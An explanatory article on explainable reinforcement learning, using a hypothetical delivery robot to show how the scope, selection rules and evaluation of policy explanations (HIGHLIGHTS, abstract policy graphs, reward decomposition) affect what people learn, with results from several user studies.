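# Explaining learned policies: how scope, timing and format affect what people learn

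## What a learned policy is and how explanations of it are tested

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer program acquired through training. Such programs play Go, poker and video games, and researchers also train them to control robots and drive cars. The rule is usually a neural network, a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell by reading the weights what the program will do or why. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain this. Engineers want explanations so they can find faults before and after a machine goes into service, and people who work beside the machine want to know when to rely on it.

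An explanation succeeds only if somebody learns something true from it. What people learn may depend on how much of the policy the explanation covers, the stage at which it was produced, and whether it is a sentence, a picture or a set of rules.

### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the learner, or agent, receives a description of its situation (the *state*) and picks one of the available moves (the *action*). The situation changes, and the agent receives a number (the *reward*) that reflects how desirable the task's designer considers the outcome. The *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, written π(s) = a. Some policies give a probability for each action instead of a single action.

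Training adjusts the policy to maximize total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 twenty steps ahead counts as about 3.6.

The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Many agents simply take the action with the highest Q-value. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard rule by which one widely used method, Q-learning, arrives at these numbers:

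Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of each correction. After every step, the agent moves its estimate a little towards the reward it got plus the discounted value of the best next action. Over many repetitions, the value of a distant reward spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that led to it.

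This also makes a single action hard to explain. A program that learns to label photographs gets feedback on every label, but as Bekkemoen (2023) points out in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a reinforcement learning agent may get none for most of its actions, so it has to weigh distant consequences. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, note that a decision may depend on expectations about the future at least as much as on what the agent currently observes. Somebody who watches a robot turn away from a parcel sees the drawback at once, but the benefit may come a hundred steps later, and nothing in the robot's present surroundings shows it. In Bekkemoen's assessment, methods that mark which parts of the present input influenced a choice cannot answer "why" when the reason is a long-term consequence.

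### A delivery robot

For example, a hypothetical delivery robot receives three pieces of information: its battery level, its distance to the next parcel, and whether the corridor light is on. It has two actions, charge and deliver. It earns reward for delivering parcels and loses reward if its battery dies on the way.

After training, the robot charges whenever its battery is below 30%. Otherwise it delivers when the light is on and charges when the light is off. The light has no bearing on deliveries, so the second half of the rule is a useless habit that the robot picked up in training. The distance to the parcel makes no difference to its choice. The battery is below 30% in 20% of the states the robot visits and the light is off in 5% of them, independently of each other, which gives three situations:

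| Situation | Share of visited states | Q-value of charging | Q-value of delivering | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery below 30%, light on or off | 20% | 3 | −5 | Charge |
| Battery 30% or more, light on | 76% | 5.2 | 8.0 | Deliver |
| Battery 30% or more, light off | 4% | 5.2 | 5.0 | Charge |

The habit is visible in only 4% of states, because the robot would charge anyway when its battery is low. In a dark corridor with a healthy battery, charging beats delivering by only 0.2 points, compared with 8 points when the battery is low. An owner could watch the robot for an afternoon and conclude that it behaves sensibly.

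Explaining a learned policy involves three choices. *Scope* is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. A per-decision explanation ("local" in the literature) accounts for one action in one state, while a whole-policy explanation ("global") describes how the agent behaves across its states. *Timing* is when the explanation is produced. Designers can build a readable policy from the start ("intrinsic"), produce explanations during training, or apply a separate method to a finished policy ("post-hoc"). *Format* is the form the explanation takes, such as text, an image, a list of feature weights, a set of rules or a video.

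### What people can learn, and how to test it

Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tie interpretability to whether non-experts can predict what the model will do. An explanation might also help a robot's owner work out what the robot is trying to achieve, why it failed, or whether to buy a different one. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, collected tests for several of these abilities. In all of them, researchers score what participants do rather than relying on what they say about the explanation.

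In a prediction test, the experimenter shows people a state and asks what the agent will do next. The score is the share of answers that match the agent's actual choice. According to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), most earlier studies with a scored task used some version of this test. It is easy to run and mark, at least where the agent has only a few possible actions. Gyevnar and Towers also point out that an explanation that names the next action gives away the answer, so the test excludes a whole class of explanations that might be useful in practice. They add that an agent may take thousands of actions on the way to a goal, so a correct guess about one of them reveals little about what the goal is.

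Predictions can also be easy to guess, so a prediction score means little unless the reader knows which states the experimenter picked. In the robot example, a person who has learned nothing and always answers "deliver" is right in 76% of the states the robot visits. A person who has learned the battery rule but knows nothing about the light is right in 96%. If the experimenter instead draws equal numbers of questions from the three rows of the table, the same two people score 33% and 67%, compared with 100% for someone who knows the whole policy.

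Goal identification tests whether people understand an agent's longer-term aim. Researchers train several agents in the same environment, each on a different reward, and ask people which reward a given agent was pursuing. Towers and colleagues did this with the video game Ms. Pac-Man. One agent earned a point for every dot it ate, and another for every energy pill and every ghost. A third earned half a point for each moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point for each moment alive, so it learned to die as fast as it could. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour and chose among four descriptions of its goal. The researchers know the right answer because they wrote the rewards, but they have to design and train a separate agent for each goal. The delivery robot's goal would be hard to identify, because someone who saw it leave for the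 charger with its battery at 80% could reasonably conclude that its goal was to keep the battery full.

An agent has short-term aims, or sub-goals, that fall between its next action and its final goal. Gyevnar and Towers would like to test people on these too, but they know of no objective way to establish an agent's "true" sub-goal, so researchers would have to label the states by hand.

Researchers can also ask people what would have to change for the agent to act differently. If the corridor is dark and the robot's battery is at 80%, turning on the light is enough to make it deliver. If the battery is at 25% instead, it also has to be charged to at least 30%. A person who gets both cases right has understood how the two conditions combine. The question doesn't test this understanding if the explanation already shows the required change, because people can just read off the answer.

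Finding the cause of a failure is closer to what an engineer or owner does. Singh and colleagues trained agents to make coffee in a small two-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft, with odd ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. They then changed the world in four ways, by removing an object the agent didn't need and by moving, blocking or removing one it did. Participants watched a video of the agent going wrong and looked at four snapshots from it. One group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to take the right action. Everyone then diagnosed the failure by choosing from a list of four objects and a list of four things that might have happened to them. The group with the extra pictures diagnosed 64.9% of failures correctly, compared with 26.5% for the other group, and did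 better in each of the four scenarios.

That is a large difference on a practical task, but the researchers had deliberately made the agents brittle, so that small changes would make them fail. Participants could also see the pictures while they answered. The result shows that people could diagnose a failure while looking at the explanation, which is a different skill from predicting the next one without it.

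Sometimes the decision is which agent to use. Towers and colleagues describe a test by Yael Septon and colleagues, who trained agents on rewards ranked from sensible to irrational, showed people a random pair of agents, and asked which was better. The delivery robot might be compared with an otherwise identical robot that lacks the light habit. The two would act alike in 96% of the states the first one visits, so an explanation would help a buyer only if it drew attention to the remaining 4%.

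When people and agents work together, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how much of the task the team completes and how often its members get in each other's way. A team can do well without any explanation, so a good score doesn't by itself show that the explanation helped. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend recording how long people take to answer, as a noisy measure of mental effort.

### Opinions, fidelity and comprehension

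Many studies instead measure what people think of the explanation. Singh and colleagues did this in addition to their diagnosis task. They asked seven questions about satisfaction and eight about trust, each on a five-point scale, and had participants rate their mental workload on NASA's six-question form. The group with the extra pictures reported more satisfaction, more trust and less effort. The researchers could not have told from these ratings alone whether those participants had found the faults.

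Gyevnar and Towers argue that such ratings show what people think of an explanation but not whether it works for its purpose. Ratings may also change with the wording of the questions and with who answers them, which makes results hard to reproduce. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, had already warned that it is not enough to ask whether people believe an explanation is useful. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, for example, people's ratings of the explanations did not track their accuracy. Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings alongside scored tests. People may not adopt a tool they dislike, and a person who is confident and wrong may be worse off than one who never saw an explanation.

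The word "objective" causes some confusion because it is used in two ways. Gyevnar and Towers use it for measurements of what people do. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "objective assessment" only for measurements that involve no human feedback, such as the agent's actions and the reward it collects, so a method can pass every test of this second kind without anyone looking at its explanations.

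The most common measurement of that second sort is *fidelity*, which is how closely an explanation matches the policy. Suppose someone explains the delivery robot with the rule "charge below 30%, otherwise deliver". The rule picks the same action as the robot in 96% of visited states, so its fidelity is 96%. Anyone can understand the rule in a few seconds, but even someone who understands it perfectly will be wrong about what the robot does in every dark corridor it enters with a healthy battery. A printout of all the weights in the robot's neural network matches the policy exactly, but nobody can learn anything from it.

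Comprehension is what a person takes from an explanation, and fidelity is how accurately the explanation describes the policy. A person can give a wrong answer in a prediction test because either one failed, so the test alone can't show which needs fixing. To find out, a researcher has to ask people what the *explanation* implies, and separately compare the explanation with the policy. Milani and colleagues are particularly wary of fluent text that a system generates after the fact by imitating the way people justify their own actions. Readers may understand the text fully and trust the agent more, even though the text isn't based on how the agent made its decision.

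### Comparing people, and allowing for luck

Researchers need a comparison to interpret a test score. In a *between-subjects* design, each participant sees only one version of the materials, and researchers compare the groups. Singh and colleagues assigned 37 people to the version with explanations and 33 to the version without. Participants can't carry over what they learned from one version to the other, but with groups this small, one group may happen to have more capable people.

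In a *within-subjects* design, every participant sees every version. In the study by Towers and colleagues, each of the 100 participants worked with all four kinds of explanation in random order. Differences in ability matter much less in this design because each person's results are compared with their own results on the other versions. The drawbacks are fatigue, possible carry-over from one explanation to the next, and less time for each explanation. Participants answered only four goal questions for each kind of explanation, and the researchers later wrote that they would want more questions.

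*Chance level* is the score that pure guessing would produce. It is 50% for a choice between charging and delivering, 25% for a choice among four goals, and 1 in 16, or about 6%, for Singh and colleagues' combinations of four objects and four events. Guessing can look good when there are only a few questions. Someone who guesses at four questions with four options each has a 68% chance of getting at least one right. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, 67 of the 100 participants got at least one right using a saliency map, an image that marks the parts of the input that most affected a decision. Guessing alone would produce about the same result.

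Explanations also need to be compared with no explanation, not just with chance. In the coffee experiment, participants who saw no explanations still found the cause 26.5% of the time, four times the chance level, because the video and the snapshots already contained clues. The fair measure of what the explanations added is therefore the increase from 26.5% to 64.9%. For this reason, Gyevnar and Towers advise researchers to include a condition with no explanation in every study. A plain statement of the agent's next action can sometimes serve as that baseline, and Towers and colleagues included one among their four explanations. They had no condition without any explanation, so their results show which explanations did better than others and better than guessing, but not how well people would have done with only the game screen.

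### How often researchers test with people

Most papers that propose a way to explain an agent report no test with people. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers (24%) they surveyed in 2022. Their expanded 2024 survey found them in 16 of 74 (22%), according to Towers and colleagues. Saulières made the newest and largest count, covering work up to 2024, and found that 55 of 238 papers (23%) included a user study. The surveys overlap and chose their papers by different rules, so the small differences mean little, but there is no sign that testing became more common as the field grew.

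Explainable AI as a whole appears to do far worse. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) count 128 such papers out of 18,254, or 0.7%. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and read only the 253 papers that contained one, so they would have missed any study mentioned only in the body of a paper. They argue that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

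They also found problems with the quality of the studies in those 128 papers. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether the system seemed explainable, or had them compare the new explanation with an obviously bad one. Bekkemoen adds that reinforcement learning researchers have no standard form for user studies, which makes it hard to compare results across methods. Saulières found that only 55 of the 238 papers compared their method with another way of explaining an agent.

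## Explaining one decision and explaining the whole policy

When the delivery robot turns towards its charger, its owner may want to know why it is charging now. Before leaving it alone in a building overnight, the owner would want to know how it behaves in general. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between per-decision explanations, which cover why the agent takes a particular action in a particular situation, and whole-policy explanations, which cover its general behaviour.

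The two kinds of explanation can be distinguished by which observations could prove them wrong. "The robot is charging because its battery is at 22%" applies to one state, while "The robot charges whenever its battery is below 30%" applies to a fifth of the states the robot visits and would be refuted by seeing the robot make a delivery at 25%.

Both statements are right to leave out the light, because at 22% the robot would charge whether the corridor was bright or dark. But the owner could read an accurate explanation of every low-battery decision and still not know that the robot also charges in dark corridors for no reason.

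*A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Amitai and Amir, 2024) sorts whole-policy methods into three families: readable representations of the policy or its environment, demonstrations of the agent in action, and sets of logical rules. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) calls whole-policy explanation a less mature area. Saulières's survey has more entries for policies (176) than for single actions (about 90), which seems to contradict this, but only 29 of the policy entries summarise a policy. Of the rest, 88 make the policy itself readable and 49 do the same for the description of the environment, often for reasons other than explanation.

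### Episodes, regions and comparisons

Some explanations cover more than one decision but less than the whole policy. They might cover an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. For example, an owner might ask why the robot took a particular route through its day. Saulières found 13 works that explain sequences of actions, fewer than explain policies or single actions.

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) rank recorded episodes by an importance score and pick a good one from the top of the list. At each state in that episode, they force the agent to take a different action and then let the policy continue. In Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, every forced deviation from the selected episode took longer to reach the goal. This reasonably explains why the agent took that path and not another, but it covers only that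 path. The method also works best on a mixture of good and bad episodes from training. Clifford and colleagues concede that ranking explains less for a fully trained agent, whose episodes are nearly equal in quality.

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) splits episodes into overlapping segments of 20 steps and groups similar segments from different episodes. For a simulated running robot, one group might contain long leaps and another short strides. To find out what each group contributes, *TREX* trains a new policy on all the segments except those in that group and measures how the robot's speed and energy use change. The result describes one recurring habit rather than everything the agent does.

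A region is a set of similar states. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) divides the states into regions and gives each its own linear policy, which computes the action as a weighted sum of the inputs. The statement about the robot's behaviour below 30% is also a regional explanation. It is completely accurate within its region but gives no information about the other 80% of visited states.

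Finally, an explanation can describe the difference between two policies. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) does this with an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS. One agent leads and acts in a simulation, while the program checks at every step which action the other agent would take. When their actions differ, the second agent takes over a copy of the simulation for five steps in the game Frogger or ten in a driving task. The program then returns it to the point where they disagreed, and it follows the leader again. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which states they reach.

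This can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the program ranks them. It rescales both agents' Q-values to a common range and values each state by the sum of their estimates. A disagreement ranks high if the two paths end in states of very different value. If two cars overtake the same lorry on different sides but end up in the same place, their disagreement ranks low. Viewers see the top five, with both agents on screen at once.

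### Scope and time horizon

Scope is easy to confuse with *time horizon*, which is how far into the future an explanation reaches. Krajna and colleagues call an explanation reactive if it deals with the immediate moment and proactive if it deals with later consequences. In their example, a car stops. The reactive explanation is "A pedestrian appeared in front of it", and the proactive one is "It would otherwise have hit the pedestrian, who might have died". Both explain one decision, so they have the same scope.

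For the delivery robot, the two distinctions combine as follows:

| | The present moment | Later consequences |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | It is charging because its battery is at 22%. | Charging is worth 3 points and delivering −5, because the battery could die on the way. |
| Whole policy | It charges if the battery is below 30% or the light is off, and otherwise delivers. | It delivers until the battery runs low, charges, and goes back to delivering, with some needless charging in between. |

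Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into the parts that come from different kinds of reward. By the definition used here, it covers one decision and has a long horizon, because a Q-value adds up rewards over the whole future. If the robot's −5 for delivering consists mostly of an expected penalty for a dead battery, the explanation concerns something that may happen many steps later. Krajna and colleagues put reward decomposition among the reactive methods because they classify methods by how many time steps go into producing the explanation.

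### Hard cases

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. The robot's tree would first test whether the battery is below 30% and, if it isn't, whether the light is on. The complete tree is a whole-policy explanation. To explain one decision made at 22% battery, the owner follows a single branch, which contains only the battery test. That branch is a per-decision explanation, and it leaves out the light. If the owner instead reads the branch as a rule about all low-battery states, it explains a region. Saulières classes trees as explanations of policies on the grounds that the readable policy is the main product and explanations of single actions follow from it.

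Averages are harder to classify because a single saliency map explains one decision, while an average of the maps for thousands of states describes the policy. Saulières similarly counts SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs, as a policy-level method when researchers compute it across whole episodes.

Averages also lose information. Suppose someone scores each of the robot's inputs by the share of visited states in which changing that input alone would change the action. Switching the battery between low and healthy changes the action in 95% of states, switching the light changes it in 80%, and the distance to the parcel never matters. An owner can learn from these scores that the light has a large influence, which no explanation of a low-battery decision could show, but not that the robot charges in the dark or that the light stops mattering when the battery is low.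 The owner could assume from the 80% that the robot needs light to see where it is going.

A set of per-decision explanations becomes a whole-policy explanation when somebody presents it as a picture of the whole policy. That picture can be wrong even if each explanation is right. Suppose the owner sees five randomly chosen states, each with the robot's action and the reading that accounts for it. The habit shows in 4% of visited states, so the chance that none of the five shows it is 0.96⁵, or about 82%. The owner would need to see 74 states to have a 95% chance of seeing the habit at least once.

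The content of each explanation matters too. If every explanation listed each change that would alter the robot's action on its own, the light would appear in the explanation for every state with a healthy battery, because turning the light off would send a delivering robot to its charger. The chance that five random explanations of this kind would all omit the light is about 3 in 10,000.

### HIGHLIGHTS

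Since nobody can look at every state, somebody or something has to choose which ones to show. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compared the task to that of sports scouting agencies, which put together videos of a player's key moments. Their algorithm makes a policy summary, a small set of video clips of the agent. It scores each state by how much the choice of action matters there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

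The score is the highest Q-value in the state minus the lowest. For the delivery robot, it is 8 when the battery is low (3 minus −5). When the battery is healthy, it is 2.8 with the light on and 0.2 with the light off.

The program runs the agent in simulation and computes this score at every step. Amir and Amir used 50 simulated games and a limit of five clips in their experiments with Ms. Pac-Man. Once the summary has five clips, the program adds a new state only if its score is higher than the lowest in the summary, and it removes the clip with that lowest score. Each clip lasts 40 steps, ten of them after the chosen state, so that viewers can see what led up to the decision and what followed. After choosing a state, the program ignores roughly the next 50 to keep the clips from overlapping, so it may miss a more important state soon after the one it chose.

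Applied to the delivery robot, HIGHLIGHTS would soon fill all five places with low-battery states. The states that reveal the bad habit have the lowest score, so it would drop them first. They might still appear by chance, because five clips of 40 steps contain 200 states, and at the usual rate about eight of those would be dark corridors with a healthy battery. But the program would not have picked them out, and a viewer who had just watched the robot avoid a dead battery five times could easily assume that another trip to the charger was normal.

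Amir and Amir list several weaknesses of their score, including that it depends on the worst available action, even if the agent would never take it. If the robot could also drive down the stairs, with a Q-value of −20 in every state, the three scores would become 23, 28 and 25.2. The low-battery states would fall from first place to last, although the robot's behaviour hadn't changed. A later version of the score, which Amitai and Amir used as the baseline for DISAGREEMENTS, avoids this by subtracting the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. The robot's scores are then 8, 2.8 and 0.2 with or without the stairs.

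The score also depends on the agent's Q-values, so if the agent is badly trained, states that a person would consider important may score low. This is a bigger problem when the summary is meant to find faults. The delivery robot charges in the dark because its Q-values for charging are slightly too high there, and HIGHLIGHTS would leave that moment out of the summary based on the same Q-values.

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) questions whether a large gap identifies informative states. In a small version of Pac-Man, the top-scoring states had Pac-Man right next to the food. The choice of action matters a great deal there, because he either eats the food or walks away from it. But anyone could guess what he will do, and these states don't show how he finds food from further away.

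Clifford and colleagues ran into a related problem when they averaged the score over whole episodes of LunarLander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft. The five highest-scoring episodes all ran to the 1,000-step limit, with an average reward of 117. When they multiplied the score by a measure of closeness to the goal, the top five averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207. This result counts against the original score only as a way to find the agent's best episodes, which was their aim. A fair summary should also include the agent's failures.

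#### The diversity variant

The most important states in a task are often alike, and people learn little more from five clips of the same situation than from one. To avoid this repetition, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which Amir and Amir introduced in the same paper, compares a new state's score only with that of the most similar state already in the summary. If the new state scores higher, it replaces the similar one. A less important clip can therefore stay in the summary as long as no similar state scores higher.

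The designer has to define what "similar" means. Amir and Amir suggest the ordinary geometric distance between two lists of feature values. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which extends the approach with other reasons for choosing a state, mentions measuring how different two states look and how far apart in time the agent visited them. For the delivery robot, a measure based mainly on battery level would treat a dark corridor and a bright one as the same situation, so the bright one, with its score of 2.8, would displace the dark one.

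A distance measure that gives the light more weight would help only a little. Once the summary is full, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV adds a new state only if it scores higher than the most similar state already there. The dark corridor's score of 0.2 is too low for that, so it can enter only while there is still room. The method helps keep unusual states that are already in the summary, but it doesn't favor unusual states when adding new ones. *Interestingness Elements* uses a different replacement rule, which aims to make the final set of clips as varied as possible. With a distance measure that includes the light, that rule could add the dark corridor.

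### Abstract policy graphs

A policy summary shows examples and leaves viewers to generalise from them. An abstract policy graph instead groups all the recorded states and shows how the agent moves between the groups. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a trained policy, its estimates of future reward and a record of steps the agent has taken. They discard any recorded step where the current policy would choose a different action, so that the graph doesn't describe outdated behaviour.

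The program first groups the states by the action the policy takes. It then splits the groups further, using features with two possible values, such as whether the light is on. For each feature f in a group, it computes

I = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states in which the feature is 0 and 1, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states, where a state's value is the total future reward the agent expects from it. The feature's importance is the absolute value of I. It is high when the average state values differ a lot and both settings of the feature are reasonably common. The program splits the group by its most important feature, recalculates, and stops when no feature's importance exceeds a threshold in any group.

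Grouping the robot's visited states by action gives a "deliver" group with 76% of them and a "charge" group with 24%. The charge group mixes low batteries, worth 3 points each, with dark corridors, worth 5.2. In that group the battery has an importance of 0.82 and the light 0.71, so the program splits the group on the battery. After that split no other feature matters, and the three groups are the three situations in the robot's table.

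This depends on the threshold. Topin and Veloso recommend using the smallest difference between the best and second-best action, which is 0.2 for the robot. In their own test environment, that rule gave a threshold of 1. With a threshold of 1 for the robot, the program would never split the charge group. The graph would have only two nodes, "charge" and "deliver", and the bad habit would be hidden inside the "charge" node.

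The light doesn't appear even in the three-node graph. The program describes each group by its action and the features it split on, and here it split only on the battery. The owner would see that the robot sometimes charges with a healthy battery, which is suspicious, but would have to look at the states in that group to notice that the light is off in all of them.

To link the groups, the program counts how often a step from one group leads to each of the others. Suppose that the robot's corridor light is on or off at random at each step, that one delivery in five leaves the battery below 30%, and that charging lifts a low battery above 30% in 76% of cases. These figures reproduce the shares of the three situations, and the graph's arrows would carry the following probabilities:

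| Current group | Action | Next: battery low | Next: battery healthy, light on | Next: battery healthy, light off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery low | Charge | 24% | 72% | 4% |
| Battery healthy, light on | Deliver | 20% | 76% | 4% |
| Battery healthy, light off | Charge | 0% | 95% | 5% |

Someone can follow the arrows to predict what the robot will do several steps ahead, which they can't do with a collection of clips. The predictions are approximate because each arrow is an average over its group. A robot with 31% battery is much more likely to run low after the next delivery than one with 95%, but the graph shows a 20% chance for both. The errors add up over several steps. In Topin and Veloso's test environment, a task of making an item out of components, predictions were consistently correct when chance played no part, but with chance involved they grew steadily less accurate for steps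 further ahead.

A graph also has to be small enough to read. Topin and Veloso tested versions of their task with between 32 and about a billion states. Each added item doubled the number of states, but the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. They also used the graph to explain single decisions, by listing the features that determine which group a state belongs to. With 32,768 states, the graph identified the features that mattered with over 93% accuracy after the program had seen a tenth of the states. These tests show that the graphs are compact and mostly accurate, but no people took part, so the tests don't show whether anyone can learn from the graphs.

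### Every summary has a selection rule

Every policy summary follows a rule, stated or not, for what to include. Watching the robot until one loses interest selects whatever happens first. Random sampling favours common states, and HIGHLIGHTS favours states where, by the agent's estimates, its choice of action matters most. The threshold in an abstract policy graph determines which differences between states are large enough to show. Viewers who don't know the rule may draw the wrong conclusion even when every clip is genuine. For example, the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the delivery robot could convince its owner that the battery is nearly dead most of the time, when this is true of 20% of visited states. Amir and Amir recognised this problem and wanted later summaries to convey how often each situation occurs.

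Examples can also be chosen to fill a particular gap in what a learner knows. Amitai and Amir describe methods that choose the states from which a learner could best reconstruct the policy. A learner who has seen the robot charge at 20% battery and deliver at 80% in a lit corridor can already predict its action in 96% of the states it visits. A third example from a dark corridor would add only the last 4 percentage points, but it would still be the most useful one to show.

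Comparing the robot with another agent works better here. If the owner had a second robot without the light habit, HIGHLIGHTS would produce nearly identical summaries for the two, since both would charge at low battery. DISAGREEMENTS would show only dark corridors, but it would not help if the second robot had learned the same habit.

Users can also select clips themselves. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai and Amir, 2025) lets people describe the behaviour they want to see and then plays them matching clips. Users build a query from drop-down menus, and the program translates it into a formal description of a sequence of events and searches a library of recorded clips for matches (*ASQ-IT*, 2023, an earlier version of the paper). The delivery robot's owner could ask for clips in which the robot starts charging with more than 30% battery. Every matching clip would show a dark corridor, even though the owner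 hadn't suspected the light.

However, the owner has to think of asking about needless charging. Krajna and colleagues likewise say that methods that answer users' questions can't give a meaningful explanation unless the user asks a good question. The menus also limit what the owner can ask, because they contain only the conditions that an expert defined in advance. If the expert left out the battery level, the owner couldn't ask the question.

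## What people learn from per-decision and whole-policy explanations

A clean test of scope would vary only the scope of the explanation. With the delivery robot, half the participants might read "It is charging because the light is off; with the light on, it would deliver", and the other half might read "It charges if the battery is below 30% or the light is off, and otherwise delivers". Both statements are short, accurate and about the present moment. All participants would then answer the same questions about the robot.

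Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, varied scope in a pilot survey of 82 people. They showed participants example explanations of an agent that has to cross a grid without running into traps or a monster. Some explanations covered the agent's next action and others its policy, both by describing the expected consequences. People tended to prefer the policy explanations, but the researchers asked only about preferences, so the survey doesn't show which kind taught people more. The "policy" explanations also covered only one stretch of behaviour rather than every state the agent might face, because the program simulates the agent's next several actions from its current position and describes what it will meet on the way.

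Per-decision explanations are hard to test on their own because somebody has to choose which decisions to explain, and that choice already affects how the policy is presented. For this reason, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, did not include a group that saw only per-decision explanations. Instead, they showed all participants a summary made up of selected states and gave some of them an explanation of each decision as well. This design measures what per-decision explanations add to a summary, but not how well they would work without one.

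### Choosing between agents

In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, 133 people recruited online watched video summaries of three agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. One agent had trained on the game's normal score, one only on a reward for power pills, and one on the normal score with an extra penalty each time a ghost caught it. Each summary contained five clips. Half the participants saw random clips from recorded games, and the other half saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that selects important moments that differ from each other. About half of each group also saw a green saliency map laid over the video.

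Participants then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents each time they picked the agent that scored higher. The researchers blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score. On average, participants got the following share of their three choices right:

| | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips |
|---|---|---|
| Without saliency maps | 54% | 70% |
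| With saliency maps | 65% | 71% |

People who watched random clips without maps scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned almost nothing that helped them choose. Better clips raised the score to 70%, a statistically significant difference. Random clips with maps gave a score of 65%, but the improvement over random clips alone fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). Adding maps to the better clips made almost no difference.

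Random clips and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips are both whole-policy explanations, so the clearest effect in the experiment came from how the clips were selected, not from scope. Amir and Amir had found a similar effect in two earlier experiments, with 40 and 48 people, where participants picked the better of two Ms. Pac-Man agents. They chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and more often still with the variant that avoids similar clips.

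### Working out what an agent is trying to achieve

Huber and colleagues also asked participants to describe each agent's strategy and to select up to three objects that mattered most to it. They gained points for objects that mattered and lost points for others. Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips scored about 2.5 on average, with or without maps. Those who saw random clips scored 1.5 without maps and 0.73 with them.

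The maps seemed to improve the written descriptions when the clips were well chosen. The average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.088). Most of the improvement came from people noticing that the agents relied mainly on the area right around Pac-Man, whereas the better clips helped people recognise the agents' goals. An agent's goal can be quite different from the part of the screen that influences its choices. For example, an agent trained to eat power pills may choose its next move mostly from what is next to it. Many participants also made little use of the maps. On average, fewer than one in three of their written justifications for this task mentioned them.

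Reward decomposition shows more directly what an agent is trying to achieve. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested it in two experiments. One had 127 participants and used a simulated car on a highway, and the other had 159 participants and used Ms. Pac-Man. The cars were trained on different mixtures of rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-most lane. In each experiment, half the participants saw videos of an agent, and the other half saw still images with bars showing how much reward of each kind the agent expected. As in the earlier study, either random sampling or HIGHLIGHTS selected the states shown.

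For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent valued more, or that it valued both equally. They judged one agent at a time, although Towers and colleagues describe the task as choosing the better of two agents. People who saw reward bars answered significantly more questions correctly in both experiments. Among people who saw no bars, HIGHLIGHTS improved answers in Ms. Pac-Man but not in the highway environment. Overall, people who saw bars for HIGHLIGHTS states did no better than people who saw bars for random states.

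The combination appeared to help when an agent valued two rewards almost equally. One car, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. One Ms. Pac-Man agent preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills, but its Q-values for the two were close. The shares of correct answers for these two agents were as follows:

| What participants saw | Car that preferred speed | Agent that preferred blue ghosts |
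|---|---|---|
| Videos of random states | 18% | 12% |
| Videos of HIGHLIGHTS states | 26% | 30% |
| Reward bars for random states | 44% | 20% |
| Reward bars for HIGHLIGHTS states | 55% | 31% |

These results are weaker evidence for combining the two methods than they appear. Septon and colleagues picked out these agents from a larger set of results, and for the car, the uncertainty ranges for 44% and 55% overlap. For the blue-ghost agent, the bars added only one percentage point to HIGHLIGHTS. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, and no group did better than that on this question. Only 12% of the group that saw random videos answered correctly, which suggests that many of them were misled. The maze is full of ordinary pills, so a Ms. Pac-Man agent spends much of its time eating them whatever it prefers.

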